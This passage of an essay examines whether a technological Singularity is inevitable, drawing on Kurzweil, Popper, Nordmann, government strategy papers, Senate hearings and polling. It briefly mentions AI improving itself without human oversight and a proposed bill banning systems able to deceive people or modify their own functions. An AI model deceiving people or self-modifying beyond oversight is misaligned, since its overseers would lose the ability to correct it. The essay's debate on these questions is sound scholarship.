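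Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that people must prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, but argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and that developers could easily game it. He also argued that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error. Companies would then be competing through a kind of training that the limit did not cover.

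The exchange shows that two leading rivals are willing to reveal sensitive information and discuss a common limit, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that competitors cannot begin to cooperate. The two companies have not yet agreed on a measure or a threshold. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition makes the dangers worse and insists that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A leading company may gain from a limit that keeps its rivals behind, which gives those rivals a reason to refuse.

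Amodei has since asked for laws as well as promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risk of disaster depends on how people build and govern AI, and rejects the view of its development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. The section headings of Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) list five principles for legislation. Three concern risk assessments, testing and audits, and outside evaluators with the same access as employees. The other two are a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement and a slower pace at the frontier. The evaluators would do some of the checking that Altman and Brockman left out.

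Congress has not limited how capable AI may become. The White House accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations" but does not create any. The most far-reaching proposal is the bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. According to Roll Call, it would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity, and would pause advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules. It would also ban systems with "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving people or modifying their own functions. The ban on self-modification targets the mechanism behind an intelligence explosion.

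Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. This is Vinge's argument again, and it is a fair objection to a purely national ban. The bill partly addresses it by requiring the government to seek agreements with other countries, and Representative Ro Khanna has called for a deal with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". China's president, Xi Jinping, was in Washington for a state visit that week. But Trump had just told the United Nations that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI, and promised to keep America's lead over China.

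## Is inevitability a forecast or a prophecy?

The evidence from computing, parallel invention, self-improvement and competition supports calling the Singularity likely, but not certain. Some Singularitarians treat it as certain because they also assume a teleology, in which history is bound to reach a particular end.

Teleology, or explaining something by its purpose, is harmless when somebody has that purpose. People at an AI company buy chips because they want to build a better model. Teleology is more doubtful when nobody has the purpose, as in the claim that giraffes' necks grew longer so that giraffes could reach high leaves. Darwin's theory needs no such goal, because giraffes with longer necks left more offspring. People can give up a goal they have chosen, so only the doubtful kind of teleology could make a Singularity inevitable.

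### Kurzweil's six epochs

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil divided the history of the universe into six epochs, each with its own way of holding information.

| Epoch | What holds the information |
|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atoms and molecules |
| 2. Biology | DNA |
| 3. Brains | Patterns of nerve cells |
| 4. Technology | Designs for hardware and software |
| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Brains and machines together |
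| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy everywhere |

Each epoch uses the results of the one before. DNA guided the evolution of animals with brains, and one species used its brain and thumbs to make technology. The Singularity begins in the fifth epoch, when people merge with their machines. In the sixth, intelligence spreads out from Earth and rearranges matter so that it computes as well as physics allows. Kurzweil repeated the scheme in 2024 and wrote that humanity would enter the fifth epoch when AI passed a demanding version of the Turing test.

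Kurzweil calls the last stage "the ultimate destiny of the Singularity and of the universe". In *The technology of universal intelligence* (2003), an interviewer asks him whether expanding intelligence is an end in itself, and he answers, "I suppose you could say that's an end in itself". In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, he rejects the usual view that intelligence makes no difference to the fate of the cosmos. His 2024 book describes a "millennia-long march toward the Singularity", as if people thousands of years ago were already heading there.

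Fisher and Severini say that Kurzweil presents the spread of order as the "meaning" and "purpose" of technological change. In the passage they cite, he says only that he has tried to understand the meaning and purpose of the upheaval he has lived through. Elsewhere he leaves the outcome open. He wrote in 2005 that the Singularity would also strengthen people's destructive side, "so its full story has not yet been written", and in 2024 that human survival is in question if people fail to meet its challenges. Bess argues that "destiny" has been open-ended ever since humanity became able to destroy itself, as it nearly did in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. If people can miss their destiny, the Singularity can still be a hypothesis, but it is not inevitable.

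### Does the forecast need the story?

Kurzweil reached his dates of 2029 and 2045 by estimating how much computing a brain does, extending the trend in the price of computing, and assuming that the software would keep up. None of these steps depends on his epochs, and a reader could check each one without knowing about the first three.

The epochs are only weak evidence that nothing will interrupt the trend. Evolution has already led from molecules to brains to computers, but that doesn't mean it is bound to take the next step. Shulman and Bostrom's objection to Chalmers applies here too, since success on Earth is weak evidence that the steps are easy. Suppose that life, brains and technology each had a 10% chance of following from the stage before. Only one suitable planet in 1,000 would ever produce engineers, yet all engineers would find that every step had succeeded on their own planet.

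Kurzweil argues that people are probably alone in the universe, since an older civilisation should already have spread far enough for astronomers to notice. This inference is reasonable, but it fits poorly with the idea of a cosmic destiny. If each epoch reliably led to the next, beings on planets much older than Earth should have reached the sixth epoch by now. Their apparent absence suggests that the early steps are very rare or that civilisations usually fail before the last step. If the early steps are the rare ones, the last could still be easy, but there is no known example of it.

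The epochs also follow only one branch of evolution. Kurzweil's chart of milestones includes reptiles, mammals and primates but leaves out insects and birds. A chart of the branch that led to octopuses would share the first few events but end with the octopus. Bacteria have thrived for more than three billion years without developing brains.

Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, calls the law of accelerating returns "a secular teleology of progress". She thinks Kurzweil's confidence in his dates comes less from data than from a conviction that progress has to accelerate. This seems right about his certainty but unfair to the dates, which rest on figures anyone can dispute. The forecast can be made without the teleology, but it is then an ordinary forecast that may turn out wrong.

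### Popper: a trend is not a law

The philosopher Karl Popper used "historicism" to mean the belief that history obeys laws from which people can predict its course. His main target was Marxism, but two of his arguments in *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957, also apply to the Singularity. *Historical Laws*, a 1959 essay, explains that Popper distinguished historicists who want to apply the methods of physics to society from those who think society needs its own methods. Kurzweil, with his equations and logarithmic charts, belongs to the first group.

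Popper's first argument is that historicists mistake trends for laws. Under a law, a certain result follows whenever certain conditions hold. A trend is a fact about a particular time and place, and it lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. Popper's example was population growth, a trend that may continue for thousands of years and then change within a decade. The doomsday curve of 1960 later failed because that trend changed. Popper added that historicists, who scold other people for not imagining change, cannot imagine "a change in the conditions of change". The same reply could be made to Kurzweil's complaint that most people think in straight lines.

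Scientists also need many cases to test a law, and the history of life on Earth is a single case. In a passage that Farnam Street quotes, Popper says that watching one caterpillar, however carefully, will not help anyone predict that it will turn into a butterfly. Biologists can predict it because they have seen other caterpillars do so. Economists have compared the falling costs of dozens of technologies, but nobody has a second history of technology to compare with this one.

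Kurzweil could answer by stating his law with its conditions, for example that the price of computing falls exponentially as long as people use computers to design better ones and keep supplying enough money and researchers. That would be a proper, testable law in Popper's sense. But people decide whether to keep supplying the money and researchers, so the law would not show that the trend must continue.

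Mises Wire mentions a similar defence of Marx, which holds that he described tendencies and never said they were inevitable. If that is true, Popper was wrong to count Marxism as historicism. A Singularitarian who speaks only of tendencies also escapes Popper's criticism, but gives up the claim that the Singularity is inevitable.

### Can anyone predict a discovery?

Popper came to think that his first argument showed only that historicism was a poor method. In the preface to the book, which *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes, he says that he has since refuted it "for strictly logical reasons". The refutation has three main steps:

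1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper's reason for the second step is that nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. Anyone who had predicted in 1900 that Einstein would publish *E* = *mc*² in 1905 would already have had the equation. Popper held that this applies to any predictor, human or machine. Vinge's followers similarly argue that nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do. If they are right, they need to explain how they can predict the discoveries that will lead to such a mind.

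They can answer that predicting *that* people will learn something is different from predicting *what* they will learn. Kurzweil's example is the human genome. In 1990, he says, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, and many doubted that anyone could finish within fifteen years. At a constant pace the work would have taken 10,000 years, but if the yearly output doubled every year, it would be finished in the fourteenth year. Scientists announced a finished sequence in 2003. People who had expected one by about then were right, although none of them knew the sequence in advance.

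The second step is therefore too strong if it covers every prediction about knowledge. But the genome was an unusually easy case, because scientists already knew how to read DNA and had to do it faster and more cheaply. Einstein's theory needed a new idea. Popper's argument counts against a forecast of superhuman AI if engineers still lack an essential idea, because nobody can say when someone will have it. It doesn't if larger versions of today's methods are enough, since the forecast would then resemble the one for the genome.

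Kurzweil's record supports both sides. He was wrong to expect that engineers would rely on brain scans, which fits Popper's argument, but AI passed the popular version of the Turing test slightly earlier than he predicted.

The first step also has a weakness, because knowledge influences some parts of history much more than others. Demographers can estimate fairly well how many 70-year-olds will be alive in 2040, because those people have already been born. A discovery usually changes history only when people have the money and motives to use it, and those may be easier to foresee than the discovery itself. Popper acknowledged that economists can predict what will happen under given conditions. He meant his refutation to cover history only to the extent that new knowledge affects it, but a Singularity would depend on new knowledge more than almost anything else.

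The argument is much weaker against probabilistic forecasts. A patent office cannot describe next year's inventions, but it can estimate how many applications it will receive. Likewise, a forecaster can give superhuman AI a 70% chance by 2040 without knowing how it will work, and people can judge the forecaster by how often similar forecasts come true.

Popper's point then becomes a reason to allow for surprises. Suppose a forecaster would be certain of a Singularity given everything now known, but sees a 20% chance of an unforeseen discovery that would leave the odds even. The forecaster should put the probability at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 90%. The discovery might be a physical limit on computing, a cheap way to detect forbidden training runs, which would make a ban much easier to enforce, or a shortcut that brings the Singularity sooner. Popper's argument therefore rules out certainty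 and exact dates, but a forecaster can accept it and still think a Singularity very likely.

### Snooks's charge against Kurzweil

In a chapter of *The 21st Century Singularity and Global Futures* (2020), the systems theorist Graeme Donald Snooks accused Kurzweil and others of historicism. According to Fisher and Severini's summary of the chapter, Snooks thinks the models used by Kurzweil and the others cannot support their conclusions, and that a more dynamic model is needed to explain the patterns they describe.

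This objection is only partly fair to Kurzweil's account of computing, which does include a mechanism: people use computers to design better computers. It is much stronger against the six epochs, because no such mechanism connects them all. The first atoms formed because the universe had cooled enough for nuclei to hold on to electrons. Brains developed through natural selection, and people designed computers on purpose. A line through all three on a chart doesn't show that one process produced them, or that the process will continue.

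Snooks does not reject large theories of history, though. Fisher and Severini class him with Modis as a "weak" sceptic, someone who also looks for long-term patterns but draws different conclusions. Popper would probably have doubted Snooks's project too.

### Is it a religion?

Critics often compare the Singularity with religious prophecy, and their favourite precursor is Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist who died in 1955. Teilhard thought that evolution was moving towards greater complexity and consciousness. He expected human minds to join in a single layer of thought around the Earth and finally unite with God at what he called the Omega Point. Stephens (2015), in *The Technological Singularity*, notes that Teilhard also favoured genetic engineering and imagined a worldwide communications network. Fisher and Severini mention a possible direct historical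 link between his ideas and those of the Singularitarians.

Teilhard and Kurzweil predict much the same ending, but Teilhard had a reason to think it must happen, because he believed in a God who draws the universe towards himself. Kurzweil relies instead on a trend, which cannot guarantee that ending.

Other scholars find older models in Jewish and Christian ideas about the end of the world. Geraci's *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* traces the belief that people will upload their minds into machines back to these ideas. Geraci and Robinson point to texts such as 4 Ezra and Revelation. In this tradition, a corrupt world gives way to a perfect one, where the saved live on in new and better bodies. Kurzweil similarly promises that people will escape the limits of their "version 1.0" bodies and live as long as they want.

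Kurzweil doesn't hide the resemblance to religion. He grew up in a Unitarian church that spent six months studying each religion, and he describes his family's real religion as "veneration for human creativity and the power of ideas". When a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he replied, "Not yet." But Cannon (2011), in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, argues that the Singularity is not itself a religion, though it is compatible with religious views. Good's argument about machines that design machines, for example, includes no promise of salvation.

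The Kenyon Review's *About the “Singularity”* (2013) defends Kurzweil as a prophet. It argues that asking whether his vision is accurate misses the point, because prophecies express what people think about human nature and its potential. But Kurzweil wants readers to judge him as a forecaster. He publishes dates for his predictions and then grades himself on them.

In 2012 the computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues made the most careful version of the religious charge, calling belief in the Singularity "fideistic", meaning that it rests on faith. They compared it with belief in miracles, since both concern an event that is momentous, unseen and distant in time. They looked for a proof from premises that are certain, or a good argument from experience, and found neither, but they did not conclude that there would be no Singularity.

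Their standard of proof was demanding. For example, they argued that human-level AI is not certain to arrive because human minds might conceivably compute things that no ordinary computer can, in which case AI built on ordinary computers would never match people. The futurist Michael Anissimov replied that cognitive science gives no reason to believe in such powers. Both could be right, because something can be very improbable without being impossible. Vinge replied that proof is rarely available outside mathematics, and that people planning for the future have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. His reply is a good defence of the Singularity hypothesis, but it doesn't support the claim that a Singularity is certain.

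Bringsjord and his colleagues also wrote before there was much evidence. In 2026 someone can forecast from measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research, which is not an act of faith, even though the forecast may be wrong.

### Does the ancestry of a belief matter?

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres criticise seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (together, "TESCREAL"). They trace these ideologies to the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century, whose members wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They argue that the same ideals now motivate the race to build AI that can do anything a person can. Gebru and Torres would prefer systems with a defined task, because engineers can test them for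 safety.

This history might explain why people want to build such AI and whom they expect to benefit, but it cannot show whether they will succeed. Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. The astronomer Johannes Kepler put the Sun at the centre of the planets partly because he saw it as an image of God, yet the planets do go round the Sun. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science writer Horgan suggested to Yudkowsky that the Singularity was an escapist fantasy. Yudkowsky replied that Horgan was trying to forecast facts by psychoanalysing people.

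The origin of a belief does matter when the belief itself is used as evidence. If people would expect a Singularity whatever the data showed, because they long for immortality or fear the end of the world, others can learn nothing about the data from their expectation. Fisher and Severini raise this problem with the expert surveys that Bostrom used in *Superintelligence* to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the surveyors had organised, and in one round only 31% of those invited replied. Experts who already took the idea seriously were probably more likely to attend and to answer. The surveys may therefore have recorded Singularitarian beliefs as independent expert judgement. Measurements of how fast chips have improved do not have this weakness, because the results do not depend on what the person measuring hopes for.

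### A trilemma about the word

A 2023 article in the journal *Philosophy and Technology* attacks the concept itself with a trilemma, an argument that offers three options and finds fault with each. The word "Singularity" is literal, metaphorical or nonsensical:

- If it is literal, it refers to a point where a quantity becomes infinite. Such points appear in equations but probably never in nature. A simple formula for water going down a drain, for instance, gives an infinite speed at the exact centre, which only shows that the formula fails there.
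- If it is metaphorical, it refers to a great upheaval that people predict from exponential trends. But an S-curve fits the same data, so the data do not support the prediction over its rival.
- If it is nonsensical, then so is every claim about it, including the claim that it is coming.

The article concludes that people should stop using the concept.

The literal option is a problem only for people who believe in infinite progress, and Sandberg found few of them. Kurzweil writes that he uses the term "as a metaphor" for people's present inability to comprehend such a radical change. But the historian Andrey Korotayev found that the curve that best fits Kurzweil's chart of milestones becomes infinite in 2029. Korotayev takes this as a sign that growth will start to slow around then.

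The metaphorical option is a problem for accelerating change, the version that depends most on extending a curve. But while the choice between two curves is unsettled, both should get some probability. Several of the other meanings that Sandberg collected don't need endless exponential growth. Superintelligence could emerge from steady progress, as in Sandberg's linear takeover. An intelligence explosion could level off far above the human range, as Chalmers expects. A phase transition in which AI succeeds humanity could also follow an S-curve, and in the "inflexion point" version the S-curve is the Singularity. The prediction horizon doesn't need such growth either, since it depends on how well people can foresee what smarter minds will do.

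Each of these meanings makes sense, because people can say what would count against it. If engineers built machines far more intelligent than people, and forecasts made beforehand still came true for the next fifty years, there would be no prediction horizon. The article itself accepts that people might build superhuman machines even if the concept of a Singularity is nonsense. Dropping the word would therefore not settle the main dispute, which is whether anyone will build such machines and whether anyone could prevent it.

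## Does talk of inevitability narrow the debate?

Critics say that calling superhuman AI inevitable narrows public debate, because people who believe that nobody can prevent a Singularity have no reason to discuss whether to prevent it. They argue only about when it will arrive and whether that will be good or bad. They treat the engineers and executives who are building it as the experts, since these seem to know most about the date, and anyone who doubts that it is coming seems not to understand it. The critics add that problems people could work on today look trivial next to a future in which everything changes.

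Davis (2021), in *Whose Singularity?*, criticises both sides of the argument over general AI, meaning machines with the full range of human mental abilities. Optimists promise freedom and even immortality, and pessimists warn of total control by technocrats, but most people on both sides presume that general AI is coming. Davis thinks this assumption hides the companies that have decided to build it and what they hope to gain.

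### Warnings from inside the movement

People who took the Singularity seriously were among the first to worry that talk of inevitability narrows the debate. In 1998 the writer Damien Broderick reported Sandberg's complaint about the grandest version of the idea, in which people turn into something beyond human understanding. Sandberg called this version the most dangerous because it was the most overwhelming. He said many discussions of it stopped once someone remarked that nobody could predict anything about the world after the Singularity, much as some believers end an argument by appealing to the will of God. He added that people easily came to see the Singularity as destiny, which left many of them feeling helpless.

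In the same discussion, Bostrom and Hanson both described the effect of Vinge's claim that the world beyond the Singularity is unknowable as a "mental block". Bostrom reasoned that if people could know nothing about that world, they could not know which present actions would improve it and would have no reason to try. Hanson complained that many of Vinge's fans rebuked anyone who tried to analyze that world, and asked Vinge to rebuke those fans.

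Bostrom and Hanson were objecting to the claim that nobody can predict what follows the Singularity, which would make it pointless to discuss the aftermath. The claim that nobody can stop the Singularity would make it pointless to discuss whether it should happen. Someone who holds both views has little left to debate except the date and whether to celebrate. Yudkowsky, then a teenager, came close to this position in the same exchange. He answered "Yes" to whether the Singularity would happen, "No" to whether anyone could avoid it, and "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question, to what life would be like afterwards.

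Mike Treder (2009), who managed the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, raised a more practical concern in *Singing the Singularity*. He thought that greater intelligence would probably cause some kind of break in history before 2100. But he warned that people who call such an uncertain event inevitable look as if they lack rigour, and that others will then doubt whatever else they recommend. He also saw a danger of technocracy, because if only a few very clever people can make the Singularity safe, voters and regulators are just obstacles. And if a superintelligence will soon end poverty and climate change, people may wonder why they should work on those problems now.

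Several readers replied that Singularitarians did not believe this. One said that most claimed only that a Singularity may happen and may be good. Another complained that Treder had taken his definition from something Yudkowsky wrote as a teenager and no longer agreed with. James Hughes, the institute's director, answered that perhaps ten thousand times as many people had learned about the Singularity from Kurzweil's work as from the Singularity Institute's forums, and that most of these fans simply wanted to "bring it on". His ratio was a guess, but Kurzweil surely had far more readers. Most of the public can therefore take an idea as a prophecy even when the careful members of a movement treat it as a hypothesis.

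### From "might" to "will"

*If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) describes how a possibility turns into a certainty in the course of an argument. Someone says that if a certain technology became possible, it would raise a serious moral question. By the end of the sentence, the speaker has dropped the "if" and treats the question as one that needs an answer now. A future that looked merely possible in the first half "appears in the second half as something inevitable". Nordmann, who had written the European experts' report on converging technologies, was mainly concerned with technologies for enhancing people, but he thought the pattern was general.

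One of his examples concerns research into ageing. One can reasonably say that if doctors could stop people ageing, withholding the treatment might be as bad as letting them die. But some enthusiasts go on to say that anyone who questions the research today is complicit in those deaths. They have dropped the condition and stopped asking how likely the research is to succeed. The same thing can happen with the Singularity, when "if machines far more intelligent than people are possible, whoever controls the first one may rule the world" becomes "we have to build the first one".

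Nordmann thought that growth curves made this slide especially easy. In 2002, completely paralysed patients with brain implants could, by concentrating, send a computer about 2 bits of information a minute. By 2006 they could send 40, roughly five letters. The draft minutes of a workshop on such devices suggested that, if progress continued at a similar rate, patients might communicate at about the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that no existing trend led from spelling out letters to communicating thoughts, and that "if present trends continue" had turned into "a virtual assurance".

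The forecast missed its date, but it was not absurd. In 2023 two Californian research teams reported implants that turned patients' attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, compared with about 160 in normal conversation. Nordmann could still say that these devices detect attempted speech and do not read thoughts. He was also right that two measurements four years apart were a very weak basis for a forecast. But people who had dismissed the prospect as fantasy would have been less prepared than those who gave it a modest probability.

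Nordmann also accused Bostrom of reversing the burden of proof. Bostrom had written that assuming that AI was impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, and that people should therefore consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann compared this reasoning to that of creationists who demand equal treatment because biologists cannot offer absolute proof of evolution. He was right that not knowing which of two things will happen does not make them equally likely. But Bostrom concluded only that people should take the possibility seriously, which looks like good advice after the progress of the past few years.

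Nordmann's main practical worry was that ethical concern is scarce and should not be squandered on incredible futures. An ethicist who spends a year on immortality cannot use that year to study whether tiny manufactured particles are poisonous. But the attention a possibility deserves depends on how likely it is, how bad it would be and how long people need to prepare. A 2% chance of a catastrophe that takes twenty years to prepare for may deserve more thought today than a near-certain nuisance that could be fixed in a month.

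The philosopher Armin Grunwald defended speculation as long as people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on. He would call it exploratory philosophy rather than applied ethics, because applied ethics deals with decisions that people actually face. On this view, philosophers may discuss superhuman machines freely, provided they treat them as hypothetical.

Nordmann compared this with the debate over global warming, in which people first asked whether the trend was real, then whether anyone could slow or stop it, rather than going straight to the ethics of life under water. He suggested replacing the question of what the future will bring with one that lets people say no: "why should we now accept this or that promise of a technological future?"

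### Who counts as an expert?

In late May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement, signed by many leading researchers, that compared the risk of extinction from AI to that of nuclear war. Less than two weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed steps towards governing AI worldwide, saying that "scientists and experts have called on the world to act". Fisher and Severini object that he treated the statement as the verdict of experts in general. Experts disagreed about whether advanced AI would be a threat or a blessing, and some doubted that it would transform society at all. Whether it will transform society is the logically prior question, but it gets much less attention.

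Fisher and Severini call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists". They divide both this group and the sceptics into strong and weak camps. The strong sceptics include the philosopher Margaret Boden and the economist Daron Acemoglu.

| | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| Transformationalists | AI will certainly transform society (Vinge, Kurzweil, Altman, Suleyman) | It probably will, if present trends continue and superintelligence is possible (Bostrom) |
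| Sceptics | Nobody can usefully forecast technology so far ahead (Boden, Acemoglu) | Such forecasts are worth making, but transformationalists use the wrong models (Modis, Snooks) |

Only strong transformationalists claim inevitability. Weak ones hold something like the Singularity hypothesis. Some people have also changed their views since Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025. Altman, for example, now says he would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, so he no longer belongs in the strong camp.

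According to Fisher and Severini, everyone in the debate has to answer three questions, at least implicitly, and none of the answers is open to scientific proof:

- Can intelligence exist outside biology, and would people recognise it if it did?
- Over what period can anyone sensibly forecast technology?
- Will progress speed up, stay steady or stall?

On the second question, some writers look for patterns going back to the Big Bang, while Acemoglu would not estimate the economic effects of AI more than ten years ahead. On the third, Fisher and Severini compare the growth of innovations with the growth of the bottlenecks that hold them up. Progress stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster and is steady if the two grow at the same rate. If innovations grow faster, each makes the next one easier, and the result is a Singularity. A transformationalist needs favourable answers to all three questions,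 and a strong transformationalist needs to be certain of them.

Knowing how to train a language model gives engineers no special authority on questions such as whether the history of life is a good guide to the next twenty years. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most eminent people to sign the 2023 statement, has said that optimists and pessimists about AI differ mainly in temperament, and that his own fears come from being "mildly depressed".

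But Fisher and Severini separate the three questions too sharply from technical evidence. METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up one company's research bears directly on whether innovations will keep overcoming bottlenecks. It cannot prove that they will, but it should change how likely that seems. The people who can make and check such estimates are mostly technical experts, though historians and philosophers are better placed to say how far the results generalize.

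Fisher and Severini's doubts about the expert surveys in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* matter here too, because a survey can hide where a belief came from. Suppose 60 of 100 respondents answer 2040 because they accept Kurzweil's curves, while the other 40 independently arrive at 2100. The median is 2040, and a reader who sees that date attributed to "experts" can't tell that it came from Kurzweil. Bostrom had explicitly rejected Kurzweil's arguments, but by using the surveys he may have relied on them without noticing.

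Fisher and Severini want governments to consult political theorists and philosophers of history, science and technology. They hope that governments will have more room to act if they better understand how uncertain these forecasts are, because the belief that such AI is inevitable adds to the pressure to build it first.

Consulting more people will not help much if experts dismiss them. The social scientist danah boyd observed in *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* (2024) that inventors often treat critics as "clueless about technology and anti-progress" and do not invite them to discussions. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, retells a case from the political theorist Langdon Winner. Researchers at the University of California developed a tomato-harvesting machine that helped large farms and eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. When an organisation representing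 farm workers sued the university for spending public money on it, many people called the workers' side "antitechnology". The workers objected to who paid and who benefited, which does not require hostility to machines.

### What governments and companies say

*Talking AI into Being*, by Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), is the best-known study of inevitability language in government documents. They closely read 14 strategy papers, speeches and other official texts on AI from China, the United States, France and Germany, nearly all from 2017 to 2020. They grouped the recurring themes and looked at how these fitted together.

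All four governments made much the same argument. They presented AI either as a complete break with the past or as the next step in a glorious history of invention. They warned that other countries were racing ahead, so a country that hesitated would lose its prosperity and security. They also said that the future was uncertain and needed strong leadership. As Bareis and Katzenbach point out, this last claim does not fit well with the rest, because a force that nobody can resist leaves leaders little to decide. President Emmanuel Macron combined the two ideas in a March 2018 speech, saying that the revolution "is happening today" and that "we have to choose".

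These documents support the charge that the question of whether to pursue AI gets dropped, since all four governments took for granted that their countries needed it. But they left many other choices open. German officials emphasised manufacturing and ethics, and French officials emphasised medicine and clean transport. The Trump administration wanted to remove regulations, while the Chinese government wanted to monitor society and keep order. The documents were also mostly about practical uses of AI, not a Singularity. Bareis and Katzenbach think that governments help to lock in the futures they describe by spending heavily on them. This is plausible, but the texts alone cannot show whether the language led to the spending or officials used it to justify spending they already wanted.

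Leach looked for similar assumptions in six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses gave 15 hours of testimony, and more of them came from technology companies than from any other group. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told senators that the AI "genie is already out of the bottle". Leach cites this and a very similar remark by Senator Cory Booker as evidence that senators adopted the industry's view. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker cannot have got the phrase from Dally.

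Leach has better evidence of senators dropping the industry's qualifications. At the first hearing, Altman said OpenAI was working on tools that might one day help cure cancer, but that its current systems could not. At the second, the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, mentioned curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". This is the shift from "might" to "will" that Nordmann described, though Blumenthal may simply have been speaking loosely.

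At the same hearing, Blumenthal said of experts' calls for a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the situation to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcers. Leach concludes that a belief in inevitability made Blumenthal unwilling to consider slowing AI down. This is only half right, because Blumenthal had ruled out a pause but not government control. His reason for doubting a pause was the lack of rules, which Congress could change, and in September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed that companies should need a licence to develop the most advanced AI.

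Leach also notices a contradiction in the industry's testimony. Witnesses described AI as unstoppable, yet warned that anything more than light regulation would hold it back. They could answer that regulation would hold it back only in America while China carried on, which is Vinge's argument about rivals. But then they would have to defend that argument, which they can avoid by saying "the genie is out of the bottle".

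Company executives use similar language in their essays. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) analyses passages that present AI as the inevitable culmination of thousands of years of progress and then promise prosperity for everyone. It concludes that this combination serves to justify how companies are developing AI now and the enormous investment behind it.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, also find determinism among critics of the industry. They compared three texts. The first, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded), warns that superintelligence will probably wipe out humanity. The second is a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants technology to advance as fast as possible. The third is from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which is concerned with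 the harm AI already does to marginalised people. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts treat the future as fixed unless people adopt the remedy each proposes, whether that is a worldwide halt, free markets or community control.

Someone who says that disaster is nearly certain unless governments act is giving governments a reason to act, not claiming that disaster is inevitable. Oldenburg and Papyshev make a stronger objection when they complain that each text offers only one way out. They also admit that it is unclear whether or how such ideas reach policymakers.

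There is even less evidence about the press. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that relatively few large-scale studies have examined how people talk about AI. It mentions an analysis of 30 years of coverage in *The New York Times*, which found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hopes for health care. People who worry about losing control presumably still think it can be kept. But the analysis tracked topics and mood, not how often reporters called AI inevitable.

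### Does the language change anyone's mind?

These studies all examine what people say, but the charge that talk of inevitability narrows the debate is about its effect on listeners, and there is very little evidence of that effect. No published experiment seems to have compared people who read that superhuman AI will arrive whatever anyone does with people who read that it may or may not arrive. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. With about 1,500 people in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support for a pause from 60% to 55%.

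The closest available experiment tested messages about AI's environmental impact rather than its inevitability. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) divided a representative sample of 2,142 Americans into groups that read different accounts of this impact. Positive messages made people more optimistic, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for AI. A short message can therefore change what people want governments to do. But people have reason to want less regulation of something that seems beneficial. Being told that something is unavoidable could make them want more, as when people who expect a flood demand higher walls.

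Polls suggest that the American public has not become resigned. The University of Maryland (2025) found that majorities in both parties were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but still favoured five proposals in Congress to regulate AI. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) surveyed 1,741 registered voters in February. When asked to weigh rules against keeping America's lead in AI, they consistently chose rules. This result is the most relevant, because the fear of falling behind China is the usual reason for calling restraint hopeless. These voters also took AI seriously, since 70% thought it would make their lives somewhat or very different within five years.

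The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that support for oversight persisted when pollsters worded the questions differently, and that voters preferred compulsory safeguards to either no regulation or a ban. The institute campaigns for such oversight, so its choice of questions deserves some caution, though it paired most policies with the strongest objection to them.

Executives and politicians have talked of inevitability for years, so these results would be surprising if such talk made most people feel helpless. But people can think AI is unstoppable and still want rules for it, just as people who know earthquakes will come want strict building codes. The preference for safeguards over a ban could mean that voters have considered a ban and rejected it, or that they have never seen it as a real option. The polls are therefore stronger evidence against Sandberg's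 fear of helplessness than against the charge that the question of "whether" has dropped out of the debate. They also cover only ordinary voters, and the views of a few hundred legislators, executives and investors may matter more.

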